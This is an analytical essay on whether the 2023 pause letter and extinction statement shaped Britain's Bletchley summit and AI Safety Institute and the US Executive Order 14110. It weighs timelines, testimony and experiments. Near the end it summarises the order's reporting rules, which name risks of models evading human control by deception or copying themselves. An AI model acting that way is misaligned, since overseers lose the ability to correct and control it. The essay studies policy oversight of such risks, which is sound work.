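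The timing of interviews also matters. In spring 2006 Innovation Network, an evaluation organisation, was studying a coalition that campaigned for American immigration reform. A compromise in the Senate and mass demonstrations then left the coalition's leaders with no time to talk, so the evaluators knew least about the period when the coalition was dealing most intensely with politicians. They responded with what Coffman and Reed call an intense-period debrief, an interview held soon after such a period about what triggered the events and what happened in private. For the British summit, which the government announced on 7 June 2023, the time for a debrief would have been that summer.

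### Witnesses with an interest

People who are interviewed later know how events turned out. After a successful summit, an official may remember having a plan when there was only a vague wish to do something about AI, and may connect that plan with whichever event has since become famous.

Officials also like to credit their own judgement. A minister who cites the scientists' warning in a speech may tell an interviewer that her department was already working on the problem, to avoid looking as if campaigners pushed her. She may therefore overstate the warning's influence when she gives the speech and understate it when she is interviewed.

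Opponents of a policy have a reason to exaggerate a lobby's power, since the policy looks worse if a lobby was behind it. In arguments about AI, the usual accusation is regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether some of these accusations were sincere, because the companies that made them seemed to benefit. One of its examples is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy".

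Politeness can mislead advocates as well. Coffman and Reed describe a method in which campaigners score each legislator's support and influence, and their confidence in those ratings. The lowest confidence score is for ratings based on remarks such as "love the issue" from a legislator who felt pressure to be positive in a small meeting.

Organisers claim credit for policy changes, often sincerely. In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute announced that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed later developments, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Tegmark told Albergotti that he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter", and mentioned the Senate hearings. He also pointed to the British summit in Globeistan's *AI-focused tech firms locked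 in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor*. Russell compared governments to an office worker who had ignored an email from aliens and finally read it after the letter.

Tegmark's testimony rests almost entirely on the order of events. He had led the effort and the hearings did come after the letter, so he would probably have said much the same if the letter had made no difference to the Senate. His testimony is therefore very weak evidence that it did. He may have known things that would have been stronger evidence, such as which senators had called him about the letter, but he gave no such details.

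Some of what the organisers and their allies said deserves more trust. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) conceded in its newsletter that the race between AI companies had only intensified since the letter. This was awkward for the organisers, although it was also a good argument for regulation. In the same newsletter, the institute introduced Britain's invitation to China to attend the summit with "As encouraged by FLI", which would be true even if no British minister knew of the encouragement. Bengio, whom the institute had consulted about the letter, was more careful and spoke of "a groundswell of alarm" over the six months without crediting the letter for it.

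### How a film became the reason for an executive order

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Associated Press published *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), which described how the president had come to care about the subject. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the reporters that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of recording. The report also described months of meetings with scientists, executives and advocacy groups.

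One weekend at Camp David, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which Tom Cruise fights a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, that the film had "helped inspire" the order. An AV Club headline said that Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after he saw it. The columnist Millard suggested that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise", and wrote that the film had reportedly left the president shaken. Reed had made none of these claims to the Associated Press.

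Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who teaches how popular culture can inform policymaking and has written a book about zombies and international relations, concluded in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* that the film's role was modest at best. He did not blame Boak and O'Brien for including it, since Reed had spoken on the record and readers know more about *Mission: Impossible* than about AI. Their article also covered the meetings and the fake images, but other outlets built whole stories around the film because a headline about a Tom Cruise film attracts readers. Drezner found that none of the stories he listed added anything about the order to the original report. The headlines spread on social media without mention of the months of meetings. From Reed's wording, Drezner guessed that the fake images had affected Biden more than the film had,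 and that the film had mostly affected Reed.

Drezner thought that all the headlines on his list implied that the film had inspired the order. This is slightly unfair to Deadline and IGN, which wrote only that Biden had become more worried, close to what Reed said. The exaggeration grew in small steps, from the film adding to Biden's worry, to starting it, to being a "key factor" in a policy, and some of these steps look harmless by themselves.

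The dates rule out the strongest version of the claim. The film premiered on 12 July, more than two months after the White House had met the heads of the leading AI companies. Hagy and Jones themselves mention that the order took months to prepare.

A count of articles would find many that link the Tom Cruise film to the order, but they all rely on one sentence from one man. An official's passing remark about the pause letter could be repeated just as widely, and fewer people would question it, because a warning from scientists sounds like a proper reason for a policy. Drezner checked the claim about the film because it sounded odd.

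### Seventeen interviews about industry influence

Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies influence American policy. Much of that influence happens in private, which is also a difficulty in studying the pause letter. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, one of them with a group. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and six people or groups from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four interviews were with experts at European and British think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they promised all interviewees anonymity.

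The interviewer first asked what AI regulation should achieve, which companies took part in policymaking and what those companies wanted. Each interviewee then saw a table of ways companies might exert influence, picked the most important ones and gave examples. Two of the researchers coded the anonymised transcripts independently. The team also compared the answers with press reports, academic research and other public material.

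| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet policymakers, at dinners as well as in offices | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies' money and computing power shape research that policymakers use | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release only what helps them | 9 |
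| Status | Policymakers defer to executives because of their expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies sponsor content, host events with the press or befriend journalists | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the possibility of companies using AI policy against their competitors, which is the usual accusation against large companies that seek regulation.

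One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had taken a job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. The researchers could confirm both facts from press reports, but they would need more evidence to show that the first explains the second.

A study of the pause letter could copy much of this design. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring both a bad policy outcome and a route by which the industry brought it about, and such a study should likewise specify a policy and a route by which the letter affected it. Their table of channels is less suitable. People who have just read "agenda-setting" on a list are likely to agree that it matters, so the table doesn't show how many of the 15 would have raised it unprompted. The numbers also reflect what experts believe companies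 do, not what works. Several interviewees described public relations campaigns but could not say how effective they were. The only two interviewees from government came from Congress, not the White House, which issued the executive order.

One interviewee thought that politicians copy the views of executives because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". If so, the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on the extinction statement may have impressed governments more than those of the professors. An interviewer could ask officials who saw the statement which names they remember.

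### Emails to more than 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on how to interest politicians in AI. In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, the two political scientists partnered with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They preregistered the study, recording their plan in advance so that they could not quietly change it to suit the results.

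Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, for instance about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The rest, which served as the control, gave only background on the think tank. Each of the three types came in two versions, one that stressed economic and geopolitical competition and one that stressed ethics. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar that December. The study measured clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance.

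Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases. If, hypothetically, 100 out of every 1,000 offices in the control group had responded, the other two groups would have had 128 and 134 responses respectively. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information, and found that this held in both parties, so the small gap between the two figures means little. Legislatures with more staff and money responded more, as did states with less experience of AI policy. That last finding suggests that warnings get more attention while a subject is new, as powerful chatbots were to most politicians in early 2023.

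But clicking on a message or attending a webinar doesn't show that a legislator will change policy. A click takes a second, and it may come from an assistant. A legislator may attend a webinar to prepare arguments against regulation. A message that attracts attention can also reduce support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe et al., 2021) found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

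In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) measured an outcome closer to policy, legislators' public support for proposals. Between 2016 and 2018 they ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They randomly chose which legislators would receive a lobbyist's information about pending bills or budget items, then recorded who cosponsored a bill or tweeted support. The lobbyists had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments, though the last is less informative because no legislator in either group tweeted.

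The first experiment, in a Southern state, also compared two messengers. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and a staffer from the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to different legislators, face to face. The campaigner made no difference to support, although he knew the legislature well. The staffer raised it by about 4 percentage points. The comparison was small, with 24 legislators assigned to the campaigner and 29 to the staffer, but it fits the idea that politicians discount information from people who want something. If ministers behave similarly, the pause letter would have had the best chance of influencing them if a trusted official had repeated its message in a briefing.

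Policymakers may listen to scientists more than to lobbyists. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) describes a national survey that presented American local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates. The policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence, even when it was unwelcome to their party. However, the extinction statement was a judgement about the future with no comparable body of findings to support it, and some leading researchers did not sign it.

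A famous open letter also works differently from an email. An office can delete a think tank's email without anyone outside knowing, but a minister who ignores a widely reported letter may have to explain herself to journalists, voters and colleagues. The publicity could make the letter far more powerful than any email, or it could make ministers resist so as not to look pushed. An experiment of this kind can't show which, because publicity reaches everyone and leaves no control group. State legislators also have different powers from a prime minister or a president, and couldn't have called an international summit.

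### Does Congress follow the public?

Without a control group, researchers can look at whether the public or policymakers changed first. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about five million public tweets about AI and messages about AI from members of Congress between January 2017 and January 2021. Schiff sorted both by whether they framed AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical matter, and tested whether changes in what the public talked about came before changes in Congress.

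One of his methods, vector autoregression, predicts each series from the past values of all of them. In its simplest form, with $C_t$ for Congress's messages about AI in period $t$ and $P_t$ for the public's, the equation for Congress is

$$C_t=a+\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,C_{t-i}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}g_i\,P_{t-i}+e_t$$

The $b$ terms capture Congress's behavior over the previous $k$ periods, the $g$ terms capture what the public was saying in those periods, and $e_t$ is the prediction error. If the $g$ terms improve the prediction, the public leads Congress.

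Schiff found that the public led Congress in paying attention to AI in general. When he analyzed each framing separately, the public had influence only when it discussed the economic side of AI, and its messages about ethics did not shift what members of Congress said about ethics.

The public tweeting about an issue before politicians do doesn't prove that it influenced them. When a big story breaks, ordinary people may tweet within the hour and a congressional office two days later, even if no politician has read the public's tweets. The data also end almost two years before ChatGPT's release.

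In the doctoral dissertation *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) similarly concluded that the public did not seem to direct attention to AI's ethical implications or shape concrete policies, and that the American AI agenda remained "primarily expert-driven". If that was still true in 2023, the names of the scientists on the pause letter may have mattered more to policymakers than the public attention it received.

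A similar analysis of 2023 would work better for the extinction statement than for the pause letter, which came too soon after GPT-4's release for their effects to be separated. If politicians had suddenly begun to use the word "extinction" in the days after 30 May, the release of ChatGPT six months earlier would not explain the change well.

### What an advocate saw in Parliament

ControlAI is a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its staff began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and have since briefed more than 100. They asked each one to support a public statement whose first sentence attributes the main clause of the 2023 extinction statement to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. By February 2026, over 100 parliamentarians had signed it.

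ControlAI says that, at first, the MPs and staffers who saw the text all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, so what politicians say about their colleagues' reluctance may not reliably predict what those colleagues will do. ControlAI also found that a lawmaker's party made less difference than their background, such as an interest in environmental problems or having a child who worked in technology.

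A signature is a public position, so it is better evidence of a lawmaker's views than a click. But ControlAI had no control group. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may have been the ones most open to persuasion, and some might have signed anyway after reading the news. ControlAI acknowledges that other factors helped. It also argues that AI safety needs more advocates, so it has an interest in showing that briefings work.

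ControlAI reports that many parliamentarians were unfamiliar with the threat from superintelligence when it first met them, well over a year after both 2023 statements had made headlines around the world. The group may exaggerate this, since it would like to see its briefings as eye-opening. Still, its report is a reason to doubt that the statements had reached most of Parliament, although the ministers and advisers who planned the 2023 summit may have been much better informed.

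One parliamentarian interrupted a ControlAI briefing to ask what they could do, since they could go home "very aware" and still not know. The extinction statement had left the same question open. ControlAI now tries to suggest practical next steps earlier in its meetings.

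## Did the statements lead to Britain's AI summit and safety institute?

In March 2023 the British government planned to leave AI to existing regulators and avoid new laws that might put companies off. By early November it had hosted the Bletchley summit and announced its AI safety institute. Ministers made dated announcements of most of the steps in between, so the change can be traced almost week by week.

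### Before the statements

The UK government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March, the day the pause letter became public. It asked regulators to apply a few general principles, at first with no new legal duty to do so, and repeated a warning from Sir Patrick Vallance's review that regulating too early could stifle innovation. The white paper mentions existential risk in a box about a new central team, which would watch for dangers that fell between regulators' remits. The team's job would include "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) and biosecurity risks from AI.

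Neither statement introduced British officials to the idea that AI might end humanity, because they had already mentioned it in print and called it unlikely. The remaining question is how a risk that got half a sentence in March came to dominate the prime minister's speeches by the autumn.

The government also planned the taskforce before the statements appeared. It first promised the taskforce on 13 March, one day before OpenAI released GPT-4, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of foreign and defence policy. It announced £100 million in funding on 24 April, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The pause letter can't have caused the taskforce, though it could still have affected the budget or purpose.

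More than a thousand researchers and executives had called for an emergency halt 26 days before the April announcement, but there is little sign that they influenced it. The money was for computing infrastructure and for AI in public services, and ministers hoped that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. They wanted "sovereign" capabilities, meaning ones that Britain controlled itself. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, also urged in a briefing paper that Britain build more national capability in foundation models, and one member told Tech Monitor that the country risked losing out to large technology companies and possibly China. The announcement did cover safety. In it, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability Britain could develop.

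That month, the Financial Times published an essay by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who would be running the taskforce two months later. He wrote that companies were racing to build "God-like AI", which could make the human race obsolete or destroy it, and that they should slow down. The essay spread widely. It resembled the pause letter, and the letter may have made editors keener to print it. But Hogarth had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018 and had invested in Anthropic, so he didn't need the letter to learn what the labs were doing.

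### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May. According to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks that ranged "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement six days later, so it can't explain the reference to existential threats unless someone had told Sunak about it in advance.

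The pause letter had been public for eight weeks, early enough to have influenced Sunak. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) reports the view of Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who was helping to steer the EU's AI Act. He said that Sunak only really began to sound the alarm after the letter came out in March, and that until then everyone in Britain was "asleep at the wheel".

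Tudorache, watching from Brussels, said this while complaining that Sunak saw a great risk and then did nothing about it, so it suited him to say that Britain recognised the risk late. He also described only the order of events, and he was roughly right but not very precise, because the April announcement came after the letter and was quite calm. Several other events drew attention to AI's risks between that announcement and the meeting. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, Altman testified in the Senate, and Sunak discussed AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Hiroshima.

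A simpler explanation for the phrase "existential threats" is that the three executives at the meeting raised the subject themselves. All three signed the extinction statement that month or earlier. Since they were willing to say publicly that AI might kill everyone, they would very likely have said so to a prime minister who asked about risks.

Sunak asked his guests why they had signed a worrying declaration that put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME for its January 2025 article *Ground zero for AI safety*. He then invited them to a summit that Britain was planning for November, and got each of them to agree to let the government see models before release.

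But the declaration was not yet public. Sunak may have heard about it early, since his three guests had been asked to sign it. Or the witnesses may have merged this conversation with a later one, which is easy to do after a year and a half. TIME's account slightly supports the second explanation, because it names the month of the summit, while two weeks after the meeting the government would say only that it would take place in the autumn. But the journalist may have added the month to help the reader. Sunak can't have been asking about the pause letter, because none of his guests had signed it.

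Other evidence supports the rest of the witnesses' story fairly well. The official account confirms that existential threats came up, and by 18 June the government was saying that AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. These facts make the witnesses more credible in general, but neither bears on whether Sunak knew of the declaration.

If the prime minister did know about the extinction statement by that day, he learned of it through the people who signed it, not through the worldwide press coverage. The statement would then meet a necessary condition for having led to the summit (a "hoop test") that it seems at first to fail. But according to the same testimony, Britain was already planning the summit by that day, so the statement could have prompted the plan only if he had learned of it even earlier. If the witnesses are remembering two conversations as one,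 the idea for the summit might have come later than they recall, and the published statement could have prompted it. Neither version fits the popular story well, in which the prime minister reads a famous warning and then calls a summit.

### Eight days from the statement to the summit

Sunak shared the extinction statement online when it came out on 30 May, commenting that the government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* also reports what he told broadcasters that day. He said people would be concerned by reports that AI posed a risk like pandemics or nuclear war, and he wanted them to be reassured. He pointed to things he had already done, such as meeting the three executives the week before.

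The statement plainly led the prime minister to respond to an awkward headline, but it did not immediately lead to anything else. In *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward (2023) found that the government was as committed to light-touch regulation on 31 May as it had been in March.

A week later, on 7 June, Sunak announced the summit on a visit to Washington. The third paragraph of the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) begins "Last week dozens of leading experts warned" and repeats the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons. The G7, the meeting with the labs and Britain's freedom to act outside the EU all come later. Whoever drafted the announcement wanted readers to see the summit as a response to the extinction statement. The wording and order are nearly conclusive evidence that the statement influenced how the government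 presented the summit.

This is much weaker evidence about the decision to hold a summit. Eight days is very little time to think of an international summit, agree it inside government, raise it with the White House and collect approving quotations from Hassabis, Amodei and three other executives. A government could do it, but the pace fits better with a plan that officials already had when the statement appeared, which is also what TIME's witnesses remember. If so, the statement gave the announcement a reason that newspaper readers would recognise, and it may have brought the announcement forward or shifted the agenda towards extreme risks.

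### The taskforce changes its purpose

Hogarth's appointment on 18 June is more revealing than the summit announcement because it shows how the description of the taskforce had changed in eight weeks. In April, the taskforce was going to build up British capability and run pilots in public services. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gives the taskforce's key focus for the coming months as safety research in the run-up to the summit, and omits the productivity figures included in April. Hogarth said AI safety had lacked resources while capabilities accelerated, and he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

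The taskforce's purpose changed between late April and mid-June. The extinction statement came out in that period, but so did the summit plan, and the Downing Street meeting and Hogarth's appointment also took place then, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused the change. Hogarth had published his own views on AI risk before the government hired him, and under him the taskforce would probably have turned to safety regardless of what anyone else signed.

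In June Hogarth cited the statement when he asked AI specialists and safety researchers to come and work for the taskforce. In September the taskforce took on the Center for AI Safety as a partner and Bengio as an adviser. The statement therefore probably helped with recruitment, which mattered for a new body competing for staff with labs that could pay far more. On 7 September the government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. A minister told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk "at the frontier of AI".

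The best evidence for the statement's influence on the institute is the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which Sunak gave at the Royal Society on 26 October. He quoted the extinction statement in full. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said that when so many of the developers themselves warned of it, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". The first of the three actions he described was founding the AI Safety Institute.

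Sunak stated this reason plainly, but he did so in public, a week before a summit he needed to justify, and he had other reasons. He said that companies should not mark their own homework and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also presented the institute as the next step for the taskforce, a £100 million safety team in the technology department that already had staff and access to models. The government might well have made that team permanent without an open letter.

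British officials repeated the extinction statement, or its comparison of AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war, on at least five occasions: Sunak's comments on 30 May, the summit announcement, Hogarth's appeal for recruits, the October speech, and the summit, where Quartz reported Sunak making the comparison again. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance, before considering these quotations, that the statement contributed to the institute, and that each quotation is twice as likely if it did as if it didn't. Five independent quotations would raise the probability to 89 percent, but if the last four were just Sunak and his staff reusing an effective line, it would rise only to 33 percent. The right figure is between the two, probably nearer 33 percent.

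Officials from 27 countries, along with researchers and company representatives, came to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The commentary *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) treats the Bletchley Declaration as the summit's most notable result. The declaration, as quoted in TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit*, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It does not include the word "extinction" or the comparison with nuclear war. Both China and the United States had to accept the text, and "catastrophic" was evidently the strongest wording they would both accept.

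### Warnings in private

The rival explanation that best fits the timeline is that AI companies had alarmed Downing Street before any letter appeared. For *The silent coup* in the New Statesman, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of them anonymously. In one account, Henry de Zoete, who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, arrived in Downing Street as an adviser in 2022. He told Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models, and he arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing voice deepfake.

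Sunak said in October that the companies "don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of", which resembles the pause letter's complaint that not even the creators of these systems could understand them. He could have got the idea from the letter, but if Dunn's sources are right, he could also have heard it from the creators during the briefings.

Dunn's article doesn't mention either statement. This is only weak evidence against their influence, because the article is mainly about the government's later enthusiasm for AI and spends only a few paragraphs on the events of 2023. The interviews also took place about three years after those events, and some of the dates are imprecise. Hinton reportedly warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but he didn't leave Google until the following May, so the conversation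 may have happened much later than that suggests.

The private briefings alone also do not explain why the white paper and the April announcement were so relaxed, if Downing Street had heard by early 2023 that the labs did not understand their models. Other departments may have written them, or the government may have taken time to absorb the warnings. Sunak may also have been worried but seen no political benefit in saying so until the subject was in the news. In that case, the statements made it safe for him to voice a concern that the briefings had already given him.

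Two days after meeting the three lab heads, Sunak also met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). They discussed growth and Britain's ambition to be a "science and technology superpower". Critics have seen regulatory capture in the government's contact with AI companies. But not every company liked the result. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was putting people off AI.

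### Advisers and secondments

Others credit the people around Sunak. Several had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into reducing extinction risk. Matt Clifford, who helped to set up the taskforce and then prepared the summit, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in London in June. He urged anyone who cared about AI safety to join the government or go there on secondment. He said most people in policy were still unfamiliar with the basic arguments about risk. Both statements had been on front pages by then, which suggests that they had alarmed people in Whitehall well before most of them understood the arguments.

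Not all the secondments came early enough to influence the decision to hold a summit, which was announced in June. A doctoral student whose supervisor worked on extinction risk joined the technology department as an adviser in April, early enough to matter. But the head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, was only arranging a one-day-a-week secondment in August. Her think tank gave Downing Street a paper on regulating frontier models, but it had come out in July, too late to affect that decision. The paper could have encouraged the government to narrow the summit to frontier AI in September, although the June announcement had already used the word "frontier".

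A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced AI policy and said Clifford was not part of the core movement. Governments issue such denials whether or not they are true, and this one concerned effective altruism rather than the two statements.

Haydn Belfield's account is more useful because he had reason to claim a victory and didn't. He worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and identified as an effective altruist. He said that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. Belfield was talking about think tanks, not open letters, and the letters could have been part of what had changed in the world. His remark is still evidence against the idea that clever campaigning changed the government's position.

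### A role for Britain

Sunak also needed a field in which Britain could lead. The country had left the EU, which was finishing its AI Act, and Hayward reported that the White House had turned down British requests for a technology council like the one the US had with the EU. The summit announcement said that leaving the EU lets Britain act faster. At home, Sunak was deeply unpopular and had to call an election by January 2025, and ITPro Today reported that observers saw the push on AI as image-building and an attempt to attract investment.

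All of this explains why a British prime minister would want to host a summit on AI, but not why he chose existential risk as its theme. He could have hosted a summit on medical AI or investment, which would have been more optimistic and would have flattered the same companies.

Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7, which was writing a code of conduct for AI companies. White was defending his boss, and avoiding overlap is a respectable reason for a diplomat to give. But it would be an odd reason to invent, because a government that wanted credit for foresight would say it chose existential risk for its gravity.

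His explanation also leaves room for the statements. Governments could have held a summit on extinction risk years earlier, but none had. The theme was worth claiming only if foreign leaders and company heads were willing to attend and discuss it seriously. After 30 May, the heads of three leading labs were on record that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so they could hardly decline the invitation. In Zaks's terms, Sunak's ambition and the extinction statement look like congruent causes, since he wanted a prominent role for Britain and the statement made extinction risk a respectable subject for a summit.

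### Cheung's study of the change

The academic study closest to the question is *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025), by Sarah Cheung of the University of Edinburgh. Cheung argues that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis. New generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread fears of an existential threat. People began to present AI as a danger to all of humanity, and policymakers who accepted this view changed their strategy. Cheung calls the ability to define a technology in this way *digital agenda-setting power* and thinks it is becoming a form of power in its own right.

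The method is idea-centred policy analysis. The analyst looks at how the actors in a debate define the problem and whose definition prevails, and treats the winning definition as part of the cause of the policy. This suits the British case because the official description of the taskforce changed between April and June, while the technology stayed much the same. Interests alone do not easily explain that change, since Britain wanted growth and a place in the world throughout.

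The method does not separate the effect of the statements from that of other sources, such as Hogarth's essay, Hinton's interviews and the private briefings, which also presented AI as a threat to humanity. If Cheung is right that this view led the government to act, the extinction statement very probably contributed, because it was the shortest and most quotable version. But the view might have prevailed without the statement, since by Cheung's own account the fear of AI arose after the models appeared.

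Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* compares the British summit with two other early responses to generative AI, the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These parallel efforts suggest that Britain was likely to launch some initiative in 2023 with or without the statements. Britain's emphasis on losing control of AI was more distinctive, so any influence the statements had is more likely to show there.

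### How each decision fares

The table applies the hoop test of timing to each decision and adds any more direct sign of influence.

| Decision | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce promised, 13 March | Fails | Fails |
| Existential risk in the white paper, 29 March | Fails | Fails |
| £100 million for the taskforce, 24 April | Passes, with no sign of influence | Fails |
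| "Existential threats" at Downing Street, 24 May | Passes; Tudorache's testimony is weak support | Fails, unless Sunak had heard of it early |
| Decision to hold a summit, by 7 June | Passes, with no direct sign | Uncertain, because nobody has dated the decision |
| Wording of the summit announcement, 7 June | Passes, with no direct sign | Passes; the announcement refers to it |
| Taskforce's turn to safety, by 18 June | Passes, with no direct sign | Passes; Hogarth used it to recruit |
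| Institute, 26 October | Passes; one possible echo in the speech | Passes; Sunak gave it as a reason |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Passes, with no direct sign | Passes, but its key words are missing |

The pause letter passes most of the tests only because it came early. It may have done a lot to make readers receptive to Hogarth's essay and the extinction statement, but there seems to be no public record of anyone in the British government acting on it.

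On the five levels of effect, the evidence supports these verdicts:

1. *Public attention.* Both statements won it, and the extinction statement won enough to make the prime minister respond on the day it appeared.
2. *Official agenda.* AI was there already. The extinction statement very probably moved extreme risks up the list, and the pause letter plausibly did. The summit would probably have taken place without the extinction statement, perhaps with a broader theme.
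3. *Wording of policy.* Here attribution is safe. Sunak could not have quoted a sentence that did not exist, and he built the case for the institute around it.
4. *New institutions or rules.* Neither statement created the taskforce. The extinction statement probably contributed to its turn towards safety and, less certainly, to the institute that grew out of it. There were no new rules. Ropes & Gray's *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving* had described Sunak as apparently leaning towards revising the white paper's proposals, but in October he was still promising not to rush, and the Institute for Government warned that this light touch could cost Britain influence over any global rules.
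5. *Changed conduct by AI companies.* The labs agreed to let the government examine models early, although Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found the details light. Sunak got this mainly by asking. The statement may have made it awkward to refuse, since people who compare their product to nuclear war are badly placed to object to an inspection.

A few documents would answer most of the remaining questions. The first written proposal for a summit would show whether officials had the idea before 30 May, and its covering note might show where they got it. Successive drafts of the taskforce's remit from April to June would show when safety became the priority and who made the change. The advice that recommended the institute to ministers would show whether the extinction statement was part of the private argument or appeared only in the speech. Emails between Sunak's advisers,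 the labs and the Center for AI Safety would show whether the advisers received an advance copy of the statement. The most useful document would be the briefing that officials prepared for Sunak before he met the three executives on 24 May. If it mentions the statement, TIME's witnesses remembered correctly, and officials were using the statement to brief Sunak before it was published. British government records normally go to the National Archives after 20 years, so these papers will not be public until the 2040s unless someone obtains them sooner.

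## Did they shape the US executive order of October 2023?

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. A president can use an executive order to direct government departments without a vote in Congress, but only under powers the president already has. The order was so long that almost everyone who had lobbied the White House about AI could find something they wanted in it. Only parts of it resemble anything in the statements. Biden's successor later revoked it.

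### What the order required

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an archived copy of the order, begins by listing harms that careless use of AI could cause, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security. The list does not include extinction. The order then sets out eight principles on subjects such as safety, civil rights and the government's own use of AI.

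Section 4, on safety and security, comes closest to the statements. It gives the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples of such risks are that a model could help non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, could find and exploit software flaws automatically, or could evade human control by deception.

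Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the finished models from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official guidance on testing was ready, the reports had to cover any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself.

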